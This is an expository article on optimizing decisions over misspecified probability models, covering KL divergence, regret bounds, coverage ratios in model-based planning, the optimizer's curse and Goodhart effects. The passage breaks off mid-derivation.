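# Predictive Fit and Decision Quality When Optimizing over the Best-Fitting Wrong Model

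## How a wrong model becomes the basis of a decision

In statistics, economics and machine learning, people often choose an action in two stages. They fit a probability model to data, then look for the action that is best under the model. For example, a shop might forecast demand and then decide how much to order, or an engineer might train a simulator on a robot's past movements and search it for a good next move. This method is sound when the model is right, but usually the model isn't quite right. Often none of the candidates could be, because the analyst assumed a straight line where the real relation bends, or a bell curve where the real errors have long tails. Such a model can still forecast well on average, but whether anyone should optimize over it depends on what the fitting procedure minimized and where the data came from.

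### Fitting a family that does not contain the truth

A probability model assigns a probability (or a density, for continuous quantities) to every possible outcome. A family of models is a set of probability models indexed by a parameter θ, such as all the exponential distributions, indexed by their mean, or all the neural networks of one architecture, indexed by their weights. The log-likelihood of a model is the sum of the log probabilities it assigns to the observations. Maximum likelihood picks the member of the family with the highest log-likelihood. Bayesian updating starts from a prior distribution over the members, multiplies each member's prior probability by its likelihood, and rescales the result to get the posterior.

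A family is misspecified when none of its members is the true distribution. Fitting then has to end at some approximation, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence determines which one. For a true distribution P and a model Q_θ it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y)}{Q_\theta(y)}\right].$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. For two normal distributions with the same variance σ², it equals the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ². The order of the arguments matters. The true distribution comes first, so the average weights each outcome by how often it actually occurs. The divergence rises sharply when a model gives a tiny probability to something that happens. Giving probability to things that never happen raises it only indirectly, by leaving less for the things that do.

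The link to maximum likelihood takes two lines, which Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, lays out. Divide the log-likelihood by the number of observations n. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches its expectation under the truth:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log Q_\theta(y_i)\;\to\;\mathbb{E}_P[\log Q_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_P[\log P(y)]-D(P\,\|\,Q_\theta).$$

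The first term on the right does not involve θ, so in the limit the member with the highest average log-likelihood is the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. This is the KL-closest model, which econometricians also call the pseudo-true model. The standard reference for the exact conditions is Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, in Econometrica (1982). White warned that although the estimate has a well-defined limit, it "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

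The Bayesian version is older. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that in large samples the posterior concentrates on a set of parameter values, which under standard conditions are the minimizers of KL divergence. Again by the law of large numbers, n observations shift the log odds between members A and B by about n times the difference between their divergences, in favour of the one with the smaller divergence. Berk also noted that the set may hold several points, in which case the posterior need not settle on any fixed distribution over them. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the result to families that a finite list of parameters can't describe and worked out how fast the posterior concentrates.

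Convergence to the KL-closest model can be slow. Annie Liang, in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), gives an example in which a signal comes up "a" two times in three, but the observer allows only for four in five or one in two. The KL divergences from the true distribution are 0.049 for four in five and 0.057 for one in two, in natural logarithms, so the observer eventually becomes certain of four in five. But the gap is only 0.008 per observation, and random variation outweighs it for a long time. After 1,000 signals, an observer who began with even odds still favours the worse candidate in about a third of cases, and in about a quarter of all cases favours it by more than a hundred to one. Grünwald and van Ommen describe the same behaviour in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). The posterior can need far more data to concentrate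 than it would with a correct family, and in larger families a bad member is more likely to have the highest posterior probability in the meantime. A confident posterior is therefore weak evidence even that the fit has reached the KL-closest model.

### Two steps with two objectives

To turn a model into a decision one needs a set of actions and a loss L(a, y), the cost of having taken action a when the outcome is y. The expected loss of an action is the average of L over outcomes. It has two versions, one under the true distribution P and one under the model, and only the first is what the decision maker will actually pay. Regret is the difference, in true expected loss, between the chosen action and the best available one:

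$$\text{regret}(a)=\mathbb{E}_P[L(a,y)]-\min_{a'}\mathbb{E}_P[L(a',y)].$$

The usual route from data to action is estimate-then-optimize, which Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, write as two separate problems:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{i=1}^n\log Q_\theta(y_i),\qquad \hat a=\arg\min_a\mathbb{E}_{Q_{\hat\theta}}[L(a,y)].$$

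The first problem does not involve the loss, and the second uses the data only through the fitted parameter. If the family contains the truth, Elmachtoub and colleagues find that the regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n under standard smoothness conditions. If the family is misspecified, more data bring the fit closer to the KL-closest model, and the regret approaches that of the action that is optimal under that model. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* (2025) treats this limiting regret as a natural measure of how misspecified a family is for a given decision, since more data from the same source cannot remove it.

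A Bayesian averages the loss over the posterior instead of plugging in one parameter value, but once the posterior has concentrated on a single model, both procedures recommend the same decision. The posterior concentrates because the prior gave zero probability to every distribution outside the model family. This leaves open how a Bayesian would decide after admitting that the family might be wrong.

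In *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026) examine when a decision maker can justify treating the pseudo-true value as the truth. They study minimum distance rather than likelihood, and assume that the decision maker already knows the distribution of the data perfectly. Uncertainty remains because, under misspecification, even that distribution does not determine the quantity that matters for the decision. They find priors that justify treating the pseudo-true value as the truth, but these priors take the misspecification to be vanishingly small and give little weight to large departures. If they are mixed with even a small amount of a prior that allows large departures, the posterior no longer concentrates on the pseudo-true value once the data show that the family does not fit. The plug-in decision therefore has a Bayesian defence only for someone who has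 seen that the model is wrong but still believes it is no more wrong than the data force one to admit. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson think this belief is hard to justify in many economic applications, and there is no obvious reason it would be easier to justify elsewhere.

### The predicted value as a proxy

In the second step, the optimizer ranks actions by their value under the model, but the decision maker cares about their actual value. The predicted value is therefore a proxy, a quantity optimized in place of the true goal. Goodhart's law, the general warning about proxies, is commonly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularized in the 1990s.

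*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) gives a minimal form of the law, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. A model's prediction for an action a has this form, since it equals the action's true value V(a) plus the model's error e(a). An optimizer that maximizes V(a) + e(a) may choose an action because its true value is high or because the model overestimates it. The average size of e over the data is therefore a poor guide to its size at the chosen action. The difference may be slight when there are only a few options and all resemble past practice, but it grows as the options become more numerous and less familiar.

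### Errors with the wrong weight, and errors out of sight

A shop must order stock before it knows demand. Each unsold unit costs it 1 and each unit short costs it 9, so the best order is the level that demand stays below 90% of the time. Suppose demand is actually uniform between 80 and 120, but the analyst fits an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood. The fitted distribution has the correct mean, 100, but its long upper tail puts its 90% level at 230. The shop therefore orders 230 units, at an expected cost of 130, when the best order is 116, at an expected cost of 18.

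The shop saw demand over the whole range, and its order did not change demand, so its regret of 112 comes from the criterion that picked the model. Another exponential, with a mean of about 50, has its 90% level at 116 and leads to the ideal order. It is a bad forecast, too low by half on average, with a KL divergence of 2.2 against 1.9 for the best fit. KL divergence weighs errors by how much they reduce log-probability, while the shop's loss weighs them by their effect on one percentile. Choosing a model from a family too small to get everything right means trading one against the other. The first of the two failures that a decision maker has to watch for is therefore that the fit weights errors differently from the loss, even on the data distribution (the distribution of situations and actions that produced the training data). Decision-focused learning targets this failure by fitting the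 model to minimize the loss from its decisions.

Misspecification does not always do such damage. When the loss is linear in the uncertain quantity, only the mean matters, and the exponential fit would have led the shop to the best decision. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) identifies a case that is harmless for any decision problem. If the true distribution differs slightly from the model family, in a direction that small parameter changes can imitate, the fitted parameters absorb the difference and the decision has no bias in the limit. For bounded losses, a small enough KL divergence also limits the regret on the data distribution, whatever the source of the error.

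There is no such cap in an example that Liang adapts from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. A monopolist sets a price, observes demand with normal noise of variance 1, and fits a straight line to the relation between them. Suppose true average demand is 100 minus five times the price, up to a price of 8, above which customers go to a rival and demand drops to zero. Suppose also that all past prices were between 4 and 6. The fitted line is exact over that range, so the KL divergence on the data distribution is zero. The line predicts that revenue peaks at 500, at a price of 10. The monopolist therefore charges 10 and earns nothing, while a price of 8 would have brought in 480.

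At a price of 10 the model's mean is off by 50 units, which by the formula for normal distributions is a divergence of 1,250. That number never entered the fit, because its weight was zero. When outcomes depend on the situation x and the action a, the fit minimizes a weighted average,

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim d}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\,|\,x,a)\,\big\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,a)\big)\Big],$$

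where d is the data distribution. The KL-closest model is thus a property of the truth, the family and d together, and a change in behaviour changes which model is closest. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, built a theory on this dependence. In their equilibrium, people act optimally on the model that best fits the data, and their own actions generate those data. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply the same formula to AI systems and liken the loop to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of its environment and then plans with it.

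In this second failure, the chosen action leads to situations the data hardly cover. It resembles what *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes a system out of the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. The failure may not appear under weak optimization. If the monopolist had considered only prices up to 7, the model's recommendation would have been correct.

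Thin coverage does far less harm when the family is right, because the same parameter is then correct everywhere and data from one region are informative about another. Statisticians call the problem covariate shift, where inputs in use follow a different distribution from those in training. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, with a correct family, ordinary maximum likelihood is as good as any method up to a constant factor. With a misspecified family, it can converge to the wrong answer in cases where reweighting the observations, so that those with inputs more common in use count for more, leads to the right one. However, reweighting can only amplify observations that exist. The shop could have chosen a better exponential from the records it already had, but the monopolist would have got the same line however it reweighted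 its sales between 4 and 6. A few sales at 9 would have shown that the line was wrong.

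## What a small KL divergence guarantees about a decision

A low KL divergence limits regret if the action does not change the distribution of outcomes and the losses lie within a fixed range. A shop ordering stock meets the first condition, since demand does not depend on the order, but a monopolist setting a price does not.

### When the action leaves the outcome alone

Let P be the true distribution of outcomes and Q the model. Let a_Q be the action with the lowest expected loss under Q, and a* the one with the lowest expected loss under P. Suppose that all losses lie in an interval of length B. The regret of a_Q is a sum of three differences:

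$$\big(\mathbb{E}_P L(a_Q)-\mathbb{E}_Q L(a_Q)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q L(a_Q)-\mathbb{E}_Q L(a^*)\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q L(a^*)-\mathbb{E}_P L(a^*)\big).$$

The middle difference is never positive, because a_Q is the best action under Q. Each of the others compares the expectation of a single loss under two distributions. It is at most B times their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities P and Q give to any one event. Pinsker's inequality caps that distance at the square root of half the KL divergence D. Adding the two caps gives

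$$\text{regret}(a_Q)\;\le\;2B\sqrt{D/2}\;=\;B\sqrt{2D}.$$

If the decision maker observes a situation x before deciding, the bound holds for each x separately. If future situations come from the data distribution, the average regret is at most B times the square root of twice the average divergence, because the square root is concave.

The bound would fail with a smaller constant. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time and a wrong call has a loss of 1. Someone using a model that puts the probability of heads just below 50% will call tails, with a regret of 0.10. The KL divergence is 0.0050, so the bound is also 0.10.

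Because the bound grows with the square root of D, a small divergence can still allow a large regret. Regret can't exceed B anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.5. A divergence of 0.01 allows a regret of 14% of B, and guaranteeing a regret of at most 1% of B requires a divergence of 0.00005 or less. The shop's exponential distribution had a divergence of 1.9, far too high for the bound to rule out the bad order.

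Long outcomes make this worse, because the divergence of a sequence is the sum of the divergences of its steps. A language model with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) has a divergence of 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the bound then guarantees nothing. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Coverage Principle* that this growth can be unavoidable even when the model family contains the true distribution. In one simple class of sequence models, any method that picks a model from the class can pick one with a divergence of at least H/(4n), where H is the sequence length and n is the number of training sequences.

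KL divergence is also a mean, so a slight error everywhere and a huge error on a few outcomes can give the same value. Chen and colleagues track how often the model gives an outcome at most 1/N of its true probability. They call this the coverage profile, which differs from the coverage ratio defined below. It matters when someone draws N answers from a model and keeps the best, because a good answer that the model produces N times too rarely will probably not be among them. A divergence of D limits the coverage profile to at most D/(log N − 1), but this bound is loose. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the divergence fell steadily during training while the coverage profile sometimes got worse.

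### Losses without a ceiling

If losses have no upper limit, no positive KL divergence is small enough to guarantee a good decision. Suppose a disaster has a probability of one in a million in truth but one in a billion under a model, and a precaution that costs 1 would avert a loss of 100 million. The expected loss without the precaution is 100 in truth but only 0.1 under the model. The best action under the model is therefore to skip the precaution, which has a regret of 99 even though the KL divergence is only about 0.000006. If the disaster becomes a thousand times rarer, both in truth and under the model, and the loss a thousand times larger, the regret is still 99 but the divergence falls by a factor of about a thousand. Repeating this step brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero while the regret stays at 99.

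The loss does not have to be bounded if its tails are light enough. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020) gives a general inequality that bounds the gap between two expected losses by a function of the KL divergence, if the loss has finite exponential moments under the model (the expectation of e^{λL} is finite for some range of λ). *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) applies the same idea to unbounded losses with sub-Gaussian tails (no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ). If this holds for every action, the three-part argument above gives a regret of at most 2σ√(2D). A loss with range B has a σ of at most B/2, so the earlier bound is a special case.

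The condition concerns the loss under the model, so an analyst can check it without knowing the true distribution. It fails, for example, when the cost is the exponential of a normally distributed quantity. Even when it holds, σ may be so large that the bound is of little use.

### What more data cannot remove

As the data grow, the fitted model's divergence and the regret bound both go to zero if the model family is correct. If the family is misspecified, the divergence approaches D*, the divergence of the KL-closest model, and the bound approaches B√(2D*). The regret may approach a lower value than the bound does, or zero if the model's errors don't affect the decision.

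The shop's regret approaches 112 as it records more days of demand. Under the exponential model, the shop orders 2.3 times its average recorded demand. After 100 days, sampling error typically moves the order by 2.7 units in either direction. Every extra unit goes unsold, so the regret is 112 give or take 2.7. After 10,000 days, it is 112 give or take 0.27.

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* proves more generally that, under misspecification, the regret of estimate-then-optimize typically varies around its floor in proportion to 1/√n. With a correct family, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because the correct model minimizes the true expected loss, and small parameter errors near a minimum barely change the loss. The loss usually has a nonzero slope at the KL-closest model, so small errors there change it roughly in proportion to their size.

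### When the action decides what comes next

The argument so far used one distribution P for every action. In control and planning, actions change the outcomes and also the situations in which later actions take place. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed the simplest way of learning to act in such a system, which they call Batch. It samples situations and actions from a data distribution d, records what follows, and fits a model to the records. It then computes a policy (a rule that assigns an action to every situation) that is best under the model, and runs that policy in the real system. They did not assume that the family contains the real system. For the learned policy π̂ and any rival policy π′, they proved that

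$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi')+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}+\frac{c(\hat\pi)+c(\pi')}{2}\,H\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\le\sqrt{2D}.$$

The terms are as follows:

- J(π) is the expected total cost of policy π in the real system, with each step's cost discounted by a factor γ relative to the step before.
- ε_opt measures the planner's own shortfall, that is, how much better π′ is than π̂ under the model. An exact planner makes it zero or negative.
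- ε is the model's error in predicting the next situation. It is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and true probabilities, averaged over d, and D is the KL divergence averaged in the same way.
- H equals γB/(1−γ)², where B is the range of the cost of one step. It converts errors about one step into errors about the total cost.
- c(π) is the coverage ratio, the largest factor by which π visits any combination of situation and action more often than d does.

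The proof splits the regret into the same three parts as before, but adds the coverage ratio c(π). The model's errors affect a policy in proportion to how often the policy encounters them, but the fit weights them by how often they came up in the data. Multiplying by c(π) accounts for the worst possible mismatch between these two frequencies.

H alone makes the bound uninformative unless D is very small. With γ = 0.99 and step costs between 0 and 1, total costs range from 0 to 100, while H is 9,900. Even if both coverage ratios equal 1, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.00005, and with ratios of 10 the limit falls to 0.0000005. Ross and Bagnell constructed cases in which the bound holds with equality, so it can't be improved in general. The simulation lemma, which also depends on the horizon, bounds the error in a policy's value when the model's one-step errors are small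 everywhere. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves this bound considerably for large errors and for γ close to 1, but also proves that the original is the best possible linear approximation as the errors approach zero, so an accurate model gains little from the improvement.

More data reduces only part of ε. Ross and Bagnell split ε into a sampling error, which vanishes as the records accumulate, and a modelling error, which is the smallest error that any member of the family could achieve on d. However many records there are, the bound still multiplies the modelling error by H and by the coverage ratios.

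Any method has to accept c(π′), because no method can be expected to match a rival policy that spends its time where the data are thin. The other ratio, c(π̂), depends on which policy the planner returns after the model has been fitted. Before then, one can only take the worst ratio over every policy the planner might return. Ross and Bagnell expected ratios near that worst case to be common in practice, because when a model underestimates costs in a rarely visited region, the planner chooses policies that go there, and this selection effect grows with the strength of the search. Even once the policy is known, its true ratio depends on where it leads in the real system. Simulating it in the model can't reliably show this, since the model may be wrong in exactly those places.

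If π̂ reaches a situation that has zero probability under d, the ratio is infinite, and the new policy can be arbitrarily worse than the one that collected the data. Sampling all situations and actions uniformly keeps the ratio finite, but with 1,000 situations and 10 actions it can still reach 10,000. Uniform sampling also usually requires putting the system into any situation at will, which may be possible in a simulator but not with a real helicopter. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) derives a similar bound for all policies of interest at once. The bound needs a single constant that caps the coverage ratios of all these policies, and the paper calls the guarantee "void" if the data miss the situations that an exploiting policy would visit.

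Ross and Bagnell tested Batch on hovering a simulated helicopter, with and without a delay in the controls. They tried data from three sources: small random deviations around the hover position, an expert controller, and the same controller with noise added to its commands. In each setting, Batch performed well with only one of the three. An iterative method that also collected data from its own policies did well with all three, and its bound does not contain c(π̂).

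### Two routes

A model can fit the data well and still lead to a poor decision, as a small example shows. Travellers choose between two routes, C and R, and a failed trip incurs a loss of 1. Nearly all past travellers took C. The analyst has two candidate models, and each is wrong about one route.

| | Route C | Route R |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past trips | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| True success rate | 60% | 10% |
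| Success rate in model A | 60% | 90% |
| Success rate in model B | 50% | 10% |

Model A's divergence on R is 1.76 nats, but R has a weight of only 0.001, so A's average divergence is 0.0018 nats. Model B's divergence on C is only 0.020 nats, but C accounts for nearly every trip, so B's average is also about 0.020. Each observation therefore favours A by 0.018 nats on average. After 1,000 observations, the expected log odds are about 18 nats in favour of A, or some 90 million to one, so a Bayesian who began with even odds would typically be almost certain of A.

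Under model A the best choice is R, which succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 60% for C, so the regret is 0.5. Under model B the best choice is C, which is correct.

More data with the same share of trips on R would not correct the choice of model. After 100,000 trips, the records would contain about 100 trips on R, roughly 90 of them failures, and model A's lead would have grown to around 1,800 nats. Those 100 trips would be enough to show that model A is badly wrong about R, but maximum likelihood would still choose it because R's share of the data hasn't changed. If R had made up 1.2% of trips instead of 0.1%, maximum likelihood would have chosen model B. A third model with the correct rates for both routes would have fit better than either at any share, so the mistake requires both a misspecified model family and a small share of trips on R.

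The first bound, B√(2D), does not apply here because the choice of route changes the chance of success. With A's divergence, it would limit regret to 0.06, but the true regret is 0.5. A policy of always taking R takes it 1,000 times as often as it was taken in the data, so its coverage ratio is 1,000. The ratio for always taking C is about 1. For a single step, the batch bound is the average of these two ratios times the prediction error ε. Model A has an ε of 0.0016, which gives a valid bound of 0.80. Computing ε from the KL divergence instead of directly gives a bound of about 30, which is useless when the loss on any trip is at most 1.

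### The case for the KL-closest model

There are still good reasons to minimize KL divergence, especially for a forecaster who does not know what decisions others will base on the forecast. Take an event with true probability p, to which a model gives probability q. Many decisions amount to acting when the probability exceeds some threshold c, where acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when the event occurs costs 1 − c. If c lies between p and q, the model leads to the wrong choice and the regret is |p − c|. Otherwise the regret is zero. KL divergence adds up these regrets over all thresholds:

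$$D=\int_0^1 \text{regret}_c\;\frac{dc}{c(1-c)}.$$

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) traces the result to papers from 1966 and 1989, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses it to compare ways of combining forecasts. For yes-or-no events, the KL-closest model is therefore the best in its family for a group of users whose thresholds follow this weighting. The weight 1/(c(1−c)) grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1, so it favours users for whom one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A decision maker with one known threshold incurs only the regret at that threshold, where a model with a higher total regret may well do better.

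*Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss* (Painsky and Wornell, 2018) gives another reason. It considers proper losses, which score forecasts in a way that rewards reporting the true probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, it proves that the excess loss under any smooth, convex, proper loss is at most a constant times the KL divergence D. When D is small, this is much better than a bound proportional to its square root. For example, the squared error (p − q)² is at most D/2. The loss from a decision that flips at a threshold is not smooth, so only the square-root bound applies to it. Both results also take the data distribution as given, so neither would have helped the travellers.

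Maximum likelihood can also be the better method when the model family is nearly right. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-driven Optimization* compares it with choosing the parameter to minimize decision loss directly. If misspecification is slight enough, maximum likelihood leads to very large regret less often, because it uses the data more efficiently.

*True and Pseudo-True Parameters* gives a Bayesian defence of plug-in decisions, but it needs a prior under which misspecification is vanishingly small. Andrews and colleagues study models that place more conditions on the data than they have parameters. When such a model is wrong, usually no parameter value satisfies every condition, and the pseudo-true value is the one that minimizes a weighted sum of squared violations. The prior is over the unknown violations at the true parameter value. For plug-in decisions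 to be limits of Bayes decisions, the prior must also depend only on the overall weighted size of these violations and have tails thinner than any power law. The general result further requires a bounded loss that varies smoothly enough with the action and the parameter, and a single best action for each parameter value.

The justification is stronger when the prior on the violations is normal, the prior favors no parameter value over another, and the loss is squared error, because the Bayes decision is then exactly the plug-in decision, however large the expected violations are. An agency that sets a subsidy equal to the estimated effect of a treatment could defend its choice this way.

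The general result is less robust, because with heavier-tailed priors, such as Student's t, the posterior stays spread out around the pseudo-true value even as the prior shrinks, and it spreads further the worse the model visibly fits. Andrews and colleagues propose an interval centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width proportional to the square root of the smallest achievable violation. Under every prior in their class, this interval covers the truth at the stated rate on average, however wrong the model is.

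This correction is useful, but it assumes that misspecification is equally likely to point in any direction, so that the visible misfit is a fair guide to the invisible part. That assumption fails in the monopolist example, where the line fitted past demand perfectly. The visible misfit is therefore zero, and the interval shrinks to a point even at the price of 10, where the line is badly wrong.

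### A distance that counts only changed decisions

If KL divergence counts errors that don't matter, an obvious remedy is a distance that ignores them. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport*, define one for linear problems, in which a decision w must satisfy linear constraints and costs w·x, where x is a vector of uncertain costs. Let w*(x) be the cheapest decision for the cost vector x. The loss from planning for x and then facing y is

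$$\ell(x,y)=y\cdot w^*(x)-y\cdot w^*(y),$$

which is zero whenever the plan made for x is also optimal for y. To compare two distributions, Liu and Liu pair draws from one with draws from the other and average this loss over the pairs. The result is the decision-focused divergence.

The average loss depends on how outcomes from the two distributions are paired. In Liu and Liu's medical example, the distributions describe patients' bone density at 40 and at 50, and treatment at 50 follows a plan made at 40. Pairing patients at random exaggerates the loss, because someone with dense bones at 40 usually still has fairly dense bones at 50. Liu and Liu therefore define an optimistic version, using the pairing with the smallest average loss, and a robust version, using the pairing with the largest. If the decision maker must commit to a single action before learning anything about the costs, only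 the average cost vectors matter, because the cost is linear. The regret is then ℓ applied to the two averages.

The geometry of the decision problem explains why this distance can disagree sharply with KL divergence. The linear constraints give the set of allowed decisions a finite number of corners, and some corner is always optimal. Multiplying all costs by the same positive factor doesn't change which corner is optimal, so the space of cost vectors divides into cones, each with one optimal corner. Two distributions in the same cone are at distance zero, however much they differ, while a slight shift across a boundary produces a large distance if it makes the old decision much worse than the new optimum.

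Liu and Liu also prove that when costs and decisions are bounded, the optimistic distance is at most a constant times the square root of half the KL divergence. A small KL divergence therefore guarantees a small distance, but the distance can also be small when the divergence is large. They point out that in a stock-ordering problem, a change in demand doesn't affect the decision as long as the critical percentile stays the same. This is why the exponential with a mean of about 50 led the shop to the ideal order despite fitting poorly.

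The ranking reverses on the two routes. The allowed decisions are the ways of splitting travellers between C and R, and the boundary between the cones is where both routes fail equally often. The true failure rates are 40% for C and 90% for R. Model B's rates are 50% and 90%, which fall on the same side of the boundary as the true rates, so its decision loss is zero. Model A's rates are 40% and 10%, which fall on the other side, and its decision loss is 0.5.

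That calculation used the true failure rate of R, which the analyst does not know. Liu and Liu show that the optimistic distance can be estimated with an error that shrinks as 1/√n, regardless of how many costs are uncertain, but they assume samples of the complete cost vector from both distributions. A past trip on C gives no information about R, and there is a 37% chance that nobody took R in 1,000 trips.

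## How stronger optimization selects the model's errors

The travellers compared only two routes, and one bad prediction was enough to mislead them. When a planner compares thousands of actions, many of its predictions will be bad, and choosing the action with the highest predicted value favours predictions that are too high.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect for decision analysts, who estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose the estimates are unbiased, so that the errors for any one action average out to zero. The estimate for the recommended action will still be too high on average. Let â be the action with the highest predicted value V̂, and a* the action with the highest true value V. Then

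$$\hat V(\hat a)-V(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat V(a^*)-V(a^*),$$

because â has the higher prediction and a* the higher true value. Which action is a* does not depend on the errors, so the right side averages zero, and the left side can't average less. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives this proof. The left side is the disappointment, the amount by which the chosen action falls short of its prediction.

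Disappointment grows with the number of actions, even when the individual predictions are no less accurate. Suppose all actions have the same true value, and their errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 10 predictions is too high by 1.5 on average, the highest of 100 by 2.5, and the highest of 1,000 by 3.2.

This disappointment involves no regret, because the actions are equally good and only the forecast of the result is wrong. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and that the decision itself may be perfectly sensible. The decision can also be sensible when the true values vary, here with a standard deviation of 1. The average true value of the best-looking action is then 1.1 with 10 actions and 2.3 with 1,000. Disappointment grows by the same amount, but the larger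 search is still worthwhile. Someone who knew all the true values would get 3.2 from the 1,000 actions, so the regret is about 0.95.

Disappointment is largest when the actions' true values are equal. With three actions, it is then 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and it falls to 0.54 if the true values are one standard deviation apart. The 2006 paper printed 0.22 for the second case. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a faulty simulation. Errors that all actions share do less harm. For example, plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of how much oil there is. If an error in that estimate raises every plan's estimated value equally, their ranking stays the same.

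Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each prediction as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior distribution over true values. If both are normal and the prior mean is zero, this multiplies each prediction by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(e)},$$

where e is the error. When all errors have the same variance, every prediction shrinks by the same factor. The forecast becomes honest and the choice does not change.

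### A few poorly observed actions

A fitted model's errors usually differ in size across actions, because the data cover some actions much better than others. Suppose again that there are 1,000 actions whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for 990 of these actions. The other 10 are poorly observed, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10.

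The highest prediction comes from one of those 10 actions about 99% of the time. It averages about 15.5, but nearly all of that is error, and the average true value of the chosen action is about 0.15. If the planner excluded those 10 actions, whose values are the most uncertain, and chose the highest prediction among the other 990, the average true value would be about 3.2.

Average measures of fit don't reveal this. The mean squared error over all 1,000 actions is 1.01, almost the same as when every error had a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between predictions and true values is 0.7 in both cases. Yet when every error had the same standard deviation, the search found an action worth 2.3.

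The damage also depends on how many actions the planner considers. If it considers only 10 of the 1,000 actions, drawn at random, the sample will probably include none of the poorly observed ones, and the action it chooses has an average true value of 1.5. With 50 actions the average rises to 1.8. With 300 it falls to 0.9, and with all 1,000 it is below 0.2, so a test with a weak search would not have revealed the problem.

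Smith and Winkler's remedy works here too, if the planner knows which predictions are poor. It multiplies predictions for well-observed actions by 0.99 and those for poorly observed actions by 0.01, so 15.5 becomes 0.15 and the search returns to the 990 well-observed actions. A planner who knew only the average error would halve every prediction and make the same bad choice as before. Ben-Haim objects that anyone using the Bayesian remedy has to get these distributions from somewhere. A misspecified model is a poor source because, like the monopolist's line, it can be badly wrong where its standard error is close to zero.

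Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects helps separate these cases. In the regressional type, the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal, so selecting on it partly selects noise. In the extremal type, as with the monopolist, the search leaves the range where the two were correlated. *Embedded Agency* compares this difference to the one between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the regressional type easier to handle because Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it.

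Equal errors give a purely regressional effect, while the uneven case has features of both types. Predictions and true values have a correlation of 0.995 among the 990 actions and 0.10 among the 10, and a strong search moves from the first group to the second. The errors in the second group are still unbiased noise, which shrinkage can handle, but the monopolist's mistake involved no noise. Without data from the new region, only the regressional part of the problem can be corrected.

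*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the two remaining types, causal and adversarial. In the causal type, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing one need not change the other. The correlation can still be useful for forecasting, but acting on the proxy may do nothing for the goal. In the adversarial type, other people game the proxy.

### Why the tails of the error matter

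A few very large errors did the damage in the uneven case, so the shape of the error distribution must matter as well as its average size. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* works this out for errors that are independent of the true values. Suppose a planner keeps only actions with a prediction above a threshold m. An action of true value g passes if its error exceeds m − g. By Bayes' rule, the selection therefore favours actions of value g over actions of value 0 by a factor of

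$$\frac{P(e>m-g)}{P(e>m)}.$$

What harder selection achieves depends on how this factor changes as m rises.

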